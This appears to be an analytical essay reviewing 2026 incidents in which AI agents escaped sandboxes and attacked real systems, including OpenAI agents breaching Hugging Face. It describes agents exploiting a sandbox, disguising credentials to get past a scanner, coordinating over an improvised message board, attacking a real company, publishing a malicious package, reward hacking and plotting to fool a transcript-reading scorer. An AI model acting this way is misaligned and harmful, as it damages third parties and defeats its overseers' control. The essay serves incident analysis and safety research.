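OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. When its sandbox, an isolated environment, blocked the upload, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the result.

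OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI lost control of an unpublished result that benefited the other participants.

The model made a plain error in following the wrong instruction, and OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. But the conflict between instructions doesn't fully explain why the model broke out of the sandbox and gained more access, since the block was itself a sign that OpenAI didn't want the upload. Earlier models were less persistent and gave up when they met the block, so the same misreading was harmless.

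In another session, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked its credential, the model disguised the credential. It was trying to exploit the scoring as well as gain access.

The incident closest to the broken vase began when some of the model's file searches got stuck. The model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, whether or not they were related to the searches. The command timed out, and OpenAI classed the episode as low in severity. An agent whose only goal is to get its searches working again has no reason to limit the command to the stuck processes.

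### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three breaches by three models. Each task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment, the models actually had internet access.

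Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. The fictional company it was attacking shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security firm, and the model used that firm's credentials to get further into its systems. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed at first to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number, all of which failed, before it found an email provider that didn't require one. The money, phone number, email address and account had no value for the task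 except as steps toward publishing the package.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of test set-up and operations than to a failure of alignment. This fairly describes the research model's breach, which was mostly error, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic writes that when models recognised a real system and carried on, they did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real in all four runs, and Anthropic reports this assumption in only two of them.

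### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag.

The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI didn't intend them to communicate with each other. But they all used the same internal service for installing software, and they found ways to leave messages on it and to reach the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

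According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week before the attack, agents had also sent so much traffic to OpenAI's software service that it went down. The outage was an ordinary side effect, since the agents needed the service themselves.

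OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. It also invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer.

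Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They hoped records held by Hugging Face would reveal how this scorer worked, so they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

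| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had both of the most common reasons, so the two explanations overlap. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the incident.

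The agents attacked another company to get around a scorer that read transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using one. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Trying to fool the scorer is what Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking, and the harm to Hugging Face is a side effect of it. But a term missing from the reward only partly describes what went wrong. The robot's reward contained nothing about the vase, but these agents were told to use one weakness in one target, and they often noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

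The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure fits instrumental convergence, especially as many joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them. Their attitude to their own survival fits less well, since some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs because the results would help the others. One that had little chance of passing its own task reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing from this. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain why they volunteered.

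### What training rewarded

A reward that depends only on the result favors cheating on impossible tasks. If an honest attempt passes with probability h and a dishonest one with probability q, the dishonest attempt has the higher expected reward whenever q is greater than h. On an impossible task, h is zero, so cheating has the higher expected reward if it has any chance of passing.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model tested by OpenAI has solved. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason longer.

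OpenAI found cases in training where agents had been rewarded for going out of bounds. One agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Another agent had to recreate a program by observing its behavior, but instead found a way to read the original and copied it. It was rewarded too. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

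Of all the incidents, these cases provide the best evidence that an incomplete reward encouraged the behaviour, but they don't establish how much it contributed. OpenAI hasn't published the reward functions or a comparison with a model that received no reward for going out of bounds. The model presumably also became better at finding weaknesses during the same training.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle the question because training was outside the agreed scope of their investigation and they couldn't run the main model themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, which METR expects could take weeks or months. Anthropic's account of its three breaches contains no comparable evidence about training.

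### Why the counts don't give a rate

Anthropic found its three breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. Its report is the only one from these developers with a full count of the runs searched, but the rate is hard to use because it averages over many different tests, few of which probably gave a model any reason to attack a real company. Four of the six runs came from the scenario in which a real company shared the target's name, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs of that scenario. Agents in AISI's tests took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, but they had internet access by design, so much of the difference probably comes from the tests rather than the models.

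OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. The attackers learned of the attack from that board and copied each other's methods, so for estimating a rate, the attack is closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones, and neither percentage predicts what an agent would do alone.

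The incidents that become public are an incomplete sample. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. By the time of its report, it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### What the developers changed

After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access.

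After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It restricted network access for its research systems and expanded automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios describes this and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

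OpenAI is also extending its use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. These models are meant to learn some of the terms that task rewards leave out, but they work only for behaviour they can detect. None of the changes OpenAI lists penalises impact in general.

In preliminary tests, agents attacked out-of-scope systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Clear instructions may therefore have a large effect even on agents that can already tell what is out of scope. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the tests don't separate their effects.

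Anthropic stopped all its cyber security evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a breach. It plans to monitor test runs more closely and to vet the outside companies that supply test environments more strictly. It also wants to train its models further to address the behaviour that led to the malicious package. It thinks its models might never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.
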